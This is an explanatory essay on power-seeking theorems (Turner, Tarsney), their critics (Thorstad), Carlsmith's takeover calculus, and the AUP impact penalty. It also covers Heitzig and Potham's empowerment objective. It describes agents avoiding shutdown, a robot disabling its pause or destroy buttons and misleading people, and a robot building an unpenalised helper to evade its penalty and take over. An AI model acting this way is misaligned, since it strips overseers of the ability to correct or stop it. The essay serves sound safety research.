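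Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the floor should be used to monitor a system, not to train it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. In the extreme case in the last row of the table, a system that satisfied all nine goals the person didn't have, and never the one they did, would get the highest possible score. Requiring P to be above chance would rule this out, but the system could still raise its score by steering people towards easy requests or influencing the labels.

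*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a programming assistant trained to increase a related measure, the programmer's empowerment. The assistant suggests text for a program, and the programmer accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. After such training, high empowerment would be weak evidence that programmers had kept their power, because the training rewards it. A separate check would be more informative, such as asking programmers to build things they had chosen beforehand and counting how often they succeed.

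## Using a definition to predict or limit power-seeking

Suppose the traveller is perfectly patient, so she cares only about where she ends up, and we know nothing else about her tastes. If rewards are independent and uniform, she will choose the station over the café with probability 2/3, because the station leads to two of the three final places and each is equally likely to be her favourite.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this prediction that doesn't need uniform rewards. Suppose a perfectly patient agent must choose between two actions that lead to separate sets of final outcomes. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, most reward functions favour the action that leads to the larger set.

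"Most" is based on the vote among relabelled goals described earlier, except that each goal now counts towards the action that serves it best. Whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the action with the larger set as favour the other action. For example, if the café, the beach and the museum have three different rewards, there are six ways to assign them, of which four favour the station and two favour the café.

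The proof pairs each goal that favours the café with one that favours the station. If the café is best under a goal, swapping the rewards of the café and the beach makes the beach best, so the new goal favours the station. Swapping again gives back the original goal, so no two café goals have the same partner, and there must be at least as many station goals as café goals. Goals that rank the museum first also favour the station and aren't the partner of any café goal, so more goals favour the station than the café.

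The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If shutdown is one final state and a running agent could end up in any of 999 others, shutdown is the best outcome for only 0.1% of uniform reward functions. Turner and colleagues conclude that perfectly patient agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They also caution that the result concerns where agents end up, not how they get there. For example, a robot may well pass through the centre of a room even though few goals would make it stay there permanently.

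### Where the prediction weakens

Impatience weakens the tendency because the traveller has to spend an hour at the station. With uniform rewards, the station is better for a fraction 1/2 + γ/6 of goals, where γ is her discount rate. That is 65% at a discount rate of 0.9 and 50% if she cares only about the next hour. Another theorem by Turner and colleagues holds at every discount rate, but it requires the whole sequences of states to match, as they would if the traveller also had to queue for an hour outside the café.

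Agents don't always choose the action that leads to more POWER, either. In one small environment in the paper, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But north is the best choice for only a third of reward functions drawn uniformly at random. Going north gives access to the same two final states as going north-east, plus one more. Only agents that want the extra state have a reason to go north, because the route to the other two is longer that way.

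In Tarsney's model, which ignores delay, agents that wanted one of the two shared places would choose at random, so two thirds of all agents would go north. A small delay makes the difference between a forecast of one third and one of two thirds, which suggests we should be careful about applying either figure to a real system.

### From perfect planners to trained systems

The pairing argument holds even for imperfect planners, provided that swapping two places in an agent's goal also swaps them in its behaviour. Suppose a traveller reaches her favourite of the three places 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Averaged over uniform goals, she still goes to the station two thirds of the time. Turner's doctoral thesis extends the results to many such ways of making decisions.

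An agent's ignorance is a bigger problem for prediction than its mistakes. If a newcomer doesn't know that the station exists, changing her favourite place from the café to the beach makes no difference to where she goes. Similarly, in Turner and colleagues' Appendix C, with uniform rewards, a perfect planner goes right for 3/5 of goals, while an agent that doesn't know the two rare actions goes left for 2/3. To predict what an agent will do, we have to count the outcomes it knows how to reach.

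The step from random goals to trained goals is harder because developers don't choose goals at random. Turner has also since warned against treating a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* repeats Ben Garfinkel's comparison that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this tells us little about whether a particular car will work. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

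### What the critics accept and reject

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Some means, such as gaining resources, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those means.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

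The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues show at most that certain agents would keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved more, and only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad makes the same objection to later theorems by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) and by Krakovna and Kramar (2023).

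Thorstad also objects that these theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and he thinks the most we can conclude from the theorems is that designers should use some judgment. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that under such weak assumptions only a few means are worth pursuing for a wide range of agents: preserving options, preserving their present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

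This dispute is partly about how to define power. On the definitions used by Turner and by Tarsney, having more power means having more options, so a tendency to preserve options is a tendency to preserve power. But Thorstad and Gallow are right that preserving your own options falls far short of taking control of everyone else's.

Another of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't, although existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. This is less convincing as an objection to the mathematics, because an optimal policy can be as sophisticated as its task requires, and an agent can understand a moral reason without being moved by it. Thorstad accepts that advanced systems might lack moral motivation, but says that somebody has to argue for this. He also asks whether simple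 technical fixes would remove some of the threats in the models.

An evaluator could test the basic prediction on an agent that follows written instructions. The evaluator would build a version of the fork, tell the agent which final place to aim for, and use each of the three places as the goal equally often. A competent agent would go to the station in two thirds of the runs because two thirds of the goals are there. A higher rate would be more interesting, because it would mean the agent sometimes went to the station when its goal was the café. The agent might value options for their own sake or expect its instructions to change, but the evaluator would also have to rule out confusion about the task.

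### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of power can predict every choice, but he thinks this matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Agents disagree about which partial powers are worth having, but absolute power includes all of them, so no agent that maximises expected utility can do better with any other position.

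Tarsney doubts that anyone could have absolute power in practice. But a small reduction in what an agent can bring about makes only a small difference to its expected utility, so nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

Trying to gain absolute power is more attractive to an agent that expects less without trying. Suppose success leads to the agent's best outcome, with a utility of 1, and failure leads to its worst, with a utility of 0. The agent then does better by trying whenever its chance of success is greater than the utility it expects if it doesn't try. An agent that expects 0.3 without trying needs a chance above 30%, while one that expects 0.9 needs a chance above 90%.

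Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life. He expects the usefulness of power to be of relatively little help there in predicting what AI agents will do.

He also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. We usually know something about a trained system's preferences, because developers can try to instil this dislike.

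### What the agent stands to gain and lose

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, analyses the same choice in more detail. It starts with the conditions an AI system must meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. The system must make plans and stick to them, and the plans it considers must include taking over. It must also care about the effects of its actions over a long enough period to gain the power and use it. For example, an assistant that only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a week.

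If these conditions hold, the choice depends on five things: how good the system's best harmless option is, how much it values the result of a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. We can write Carlsmith's comparison as an inequality. The system tries if

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B,

where p is its estimate of the chance of success, A is the value of the result, I is its dislike of the steps involved, F is the value of failing, and B is the value of the harmless option.

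Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company and going on the run. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, she values the stolen money at 100, her dislike of lying and stealing takes off 20, getting caught is worth 0, and keeping her job is worth 60. She needs a chance of success above 75%. Changing one number at a time gives the following:

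| Change | Chance of success she needs |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Getting caught is less bad (30) | 60% |
| She likes her job more (75) | 94% |
| She dislikes stealing more (takes off 50) | No chance is high enough |

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI catastrophe avoids these trade-offs by assuming that the AI can take over very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore what would happen if it failed, and if there are many routes, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with anything it dislikes doing. Even a slight preference for the result is then enough to motivate a takeover.

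Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip shows how much depends on this assumption. The AI takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. Taking over could add at most 0.1 percentage points to its confidence, so even a 1% risk of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make takeover a bad plan.

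Readers of Carlsmith's framework disagreed about the other numbers. One reader expected that an AI with goals unlike ours would see almost no value in harmless options. If B is no better than F, the required chance of success falls to zero, and even a desperate attempt is rational. Another thought that AI systems could usually get more by trading with people and other AIs than by fighting them, even when the systems were likely to win. Showing that takeover would be easy doesn't settle the disagreement, because an AI strong enough to win a fight may also be able to get excellent terms without one.

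In both Tarsney's analysis and Carlsmith's, the risk depends on what a particular agent can exploit. POWER helps little in estimating p. If some sequence of messages would persuade everyone to hand over control, any program that can send messages has a plan for taking over, and a simple chatbot has nearly as much POWER as a superintelligence. We need the agent's attainment capability for taking over, meaning its chance of success if it pursued that goal with its own way of planning. Whether it tries depends on its own estimate of this chance, which may be wrong, so it might make an attempt that fails or pass up one that would have worked.

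### Penalising changes in ability

Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an AI's options and controlling its motivations. He thinks researchers often focus on extreme versions of one or the other, although societies prevent crime with a mixture of both, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) combines the two differently, by giving an agent a motive not to change its own options.

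Turner developed AUP with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. As he explained on AXRP, the designer gives the agent an incomplete goal, such as crossing a room, and a set of other goals called auxiliary goals. The agent loses reward for any action that changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals. In a simple form, its adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × the average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

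where R is the reward for the task and the average runs over the auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then followed the best plan for that goal. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

In one of the experiments, an agent could reach its destination by shoving a box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or by taking a slightly longer way round. The following made-up numbers show how the penalty works if we treat each route as a single action:

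| | Do nothing | Shove the box | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ability to put the box by the window | 0.80 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Ability to put the box by the door | 0.80 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Ability to reach the lamp | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Average change in ability | 0 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Adjusted reward with λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Adjusted reward with λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

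The agent goes around the box under the stronger penalty and shoves it under the weaker one. The designer didn't have to specify that boxes matter. In the real experiments the auxiliary goals were random reward functions, and Turner said that in later work with larger environments a single one was enough. He explained informally that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, an agent that is destroyed can't achieve any goal, and one that gets faster can achieve many goals better. He began studying POWER partly to find out why abilities are linked this way.

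The formula takes absolute values, so gains count as well as losses. It would penalize an agent for the new abilities it gained by taking over a building's locks, just as it would for breaking things.

### Choosing what to compare with

At every step, AUP sets the penalty by comparing what would happen if the agent acted now with what would happen if it did nothing now. This stops the agent from interfering with events that would happen anyway. In one test, sushi moves along a conveyor belt and eventually falls off the end. An agent that tried to keep every option open would grab the sushi, but an agent using AUP receives no penalty for leaving it alone.

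The fresh comparison can penalize an agent for preventing damage that its own earlier action would cause, as Victoria Krakovna and colleagues illustrated with a door. An agent opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Since the vase breaks if the agent now does nothing, closing the door counts as a change in the agent's abilities and is penalized. Comparing with the starting situation would fix this but could be much worse in other cases. For example, an agent that cured cancer might then try to cancel out the effect by killing the people it had saved.

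Turner hadn't found a way to get the benefits of the fresh comparison without the problem of the door. Doing nothing isn't always safe, either, since a driverless car that did nothing on a motorway could crash. Turner expected methods like AUP to have trouble whenever an agent must quickly make choices it can't reverse.

He had also become less hopeful about using such penalties to control very capable systems. Even if the penalty worked, each company would have to decide how strong to make it, and competition would push companies to weaken it a little more.

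### A perfect maximiser's next move, or the agent's own

AUP measures how well a perfect maximiser could do after the agent's action. A commenter on TurnTrout's 2020 talk compared this with a penalty based on how well the agent expects it would do itself, and used the example of a button that makes the agent omnipotent.

Suppose the button is ten steps away. The agent's average ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 without the button and 1 after reaching it. At a discount rate of 0.99, a perfect maximiser that could go for the button would score 0.952 from ten steps away and 0.957 from nine, so the first step changes the score by only about 0.005. All ten steps together change it by about 0.05, although they take the agent from ordinary ability to omnipotence. As with POWER, the problem is that a perfect planner's score already includes nearly everything it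 could go on to gain.

Now suppose the penalty depends on how the agent expects itself to act. If it takes a step, it expects to keep going and press the button, so its expected ability is 0.957. If it does nothing, it expects to stay where it is, with an ability of 0.5. The first step now changes the score by about 0.46, a hundred times as much as before.

The agent's forecast depends on the penalty it is being used to calculate, so this is less of an improvement than it looks. If the agent expects the penalty to stop it later, it expects to gain nothing from the first step, and that step incurs no penalty. The commenter pointed out that this can happen when the agent has an innocent reason for the step. If the coffee machine is in the same direction as the button, an agent fetching coffee can expect to stop at the machine, so it is not penalized as it gets closer to the button.

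The penalty can still take effect where the two paths separate if the agent correctly predicts what it will do there. An agent that underestimates how willing it is to press the button will get too small a penalty. The perfect-maximiser version doesn't have this weakness, but it gives so little weight to gains that the designer would need a very large λ, which could stop the agent from doing anything useful.

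### Acting through a second agent

Both versions measure the abilities of one particular agent, which creates a loophole. As the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out, the agent can build a second agent and let it do the work.

Suppose a robot with an average ability of 0.5 builds a helper that shares its task goal but has no penalty. If the helper obeyed every command, the robot's ability might rise to 0.95, and the robot would be penalized for the increase. So the robot designs the helper to ignore some commands and, if necessary, to lock the robot's wheels. The helper restrains the robot just enough to keep its ability at 0.5, the same as if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is then zero, and the helper is free to take over the building.

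The penalty based on the agent's own expectations has the same loophole. The robot can correctly predict that it will never be able to do more than before, because the helper will keep its abilities from growing. To close the loophole, the designer would have to measure what the robot and everything it builds could achieve together. The designer would then have to decide which later events count as the robot's doing, since a robot could also persuade a person to build the helper.

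On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked why AUP measures the robot's abilities. If a robot breaks your vase, that seems bad because you can no longer put it on the table, not because the robot can't. Turner said that a large part of the reason was convenience, because the designer knows which actions a robot can take but would find it hard to list a person's. He also thought that people's losses are limited if the robot can still do the right thing and they can still correct it. The helper removes that protection because it would carry on however much people corrected the robot.

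### An AI that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham take up the alternative that Filan's question suggests, since their objective has a robot increase what people can achieve. It combines everyone's individual power in a way that gives most weight to those with the least:

present human power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people,

where I is a person's individual power in bits and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the objective protects the weakest. With ξ = 2, for example, nothing the robot could do for three people with one bit each would make up for taking the last bit from a fourth. The full objective also looks ahead in time and prefers power to be steady and certain.

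One prediction is that the robot will sometimes ask for confirmation, as in the earlier example. With the same discount rate of 0.99, the best number of requests depends on how often the person makes mistakes:

| Chance of a mistake | Best number of confirmations | Chance of getting what they want, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.964 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.856 |
| 48% | 1 | 0.519 |
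| 50% | 0 | 0.495 |

Asking for confirmation wastes time when the person is very reliable. It also doesn't help when the person gives orders at random, because their confirmations are random too. The calculation assumes that the robot cares only about the present. A robot that looks ahead has another reason to delay an irreversible action, because people can still choose while it waits. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, since a person whose orders it never carried out couldn't attain their goals.

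They also predict that the robot would make binding promises about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. They make the less welcome prediction that it might give people false beliefs about each other. If everyone would do better by cooperating but each person expects the others to cheat, the robot could increase their power by misleading them.

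### Pausing and destroying the robot

Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons a person can press, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person has more power when the robot is working. For most parameter values in their model, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button enabled unless the person is too likely to use one of the buttons, or would lose too much power without the robot's help.

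As a rough calculation, suppose the robot's help is worth 3 bits to the person. Being able to choose whether the robot is paused is worth up to 1 bit, because "paused" and "not paused" are both on the list of possible goals. If the person keeps the robot paused 20% of the time, they lose 0.6 bits on average and gain up to 1, so the robot leaves the pause button enabled. If they keep it paused 40% of the time, they lose 1.2 bits, which is more than they can gain, so the robot disables the button. The actual objective is stricter than this average because it gives extra weight to times when people have little power.

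Destruction is permanent, so even a small daily risk adds up. If the person has a 1% chance of pressing the destroy button each day, they have a 63% chance of pressing it within 100 days. Once they press it, they lose both the robot's help and the choice of whether to pause it.

This is worrying because the robot is least willing to be paused when people depend on it most. The analysis also assumes that the robot is helping. People want an off switch mainly for the case where it isn't, and a harmful robot that mistakenly believed it was helping would have the same reason to disable the switch. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to protect its own existence, and they say it isn't clear that refusing to be paused or destroyed is undesirable when refusing increases human power. But the robot would rely on its own estimate of human power, which people might need to correct.

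### A robot more powerful than the people it serves

The sum in the objective includes people but not the robot, so the objective does not penalize the robot for gaining any amount of power. There is also reason to expect the robot to seek power, although Heitzig and Potham describe gains like those of their research robot as inadvertent. Its goal is to increase human power, and having more money, computers and influence would usually help it do so. The arguments of Turner and Tarsney therefore apply to this robot as they do to others. If near-absolute power were within reach, the objective would give the robot a reason to try to get it, because it could use that power to remove many obstacles from people's lives.

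Heitzig and Potham limit how hard the robot pursues its objective by having it choose actions with probabilities proportional to 2^(β × score), where the score is in bits. At β = 1, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely as the alternative, and at β = 10 it is 1,024 times as likely. A low β reduces the damage when the robot's model is wrong, but the robot also more often takes actions that are worse for people by its own estimate.

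A deeper difficulty is that the objective measures what people can achieve given how the robot will behave. A robot that controlled everything and reliably did whatever anyone asked would, like Tarsney's deferential friends ordering pizza, give the people around it a great deal of power. Their measured power might be 10 bits with the robot's cooperation and 2 without it, and the objective would count all 10. If a fault, a theft or later training then changed the robot's behaviour, they could lose 8 of those bits at once.

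Heitzig and Potham suggest that the designer could make the robot assume that, with some small probability, it will start to act at random or even try to minimise human power. The robot would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it, and perhaps to leave the destroy button working. How much independence people kept would depend on the probability the designer chose.
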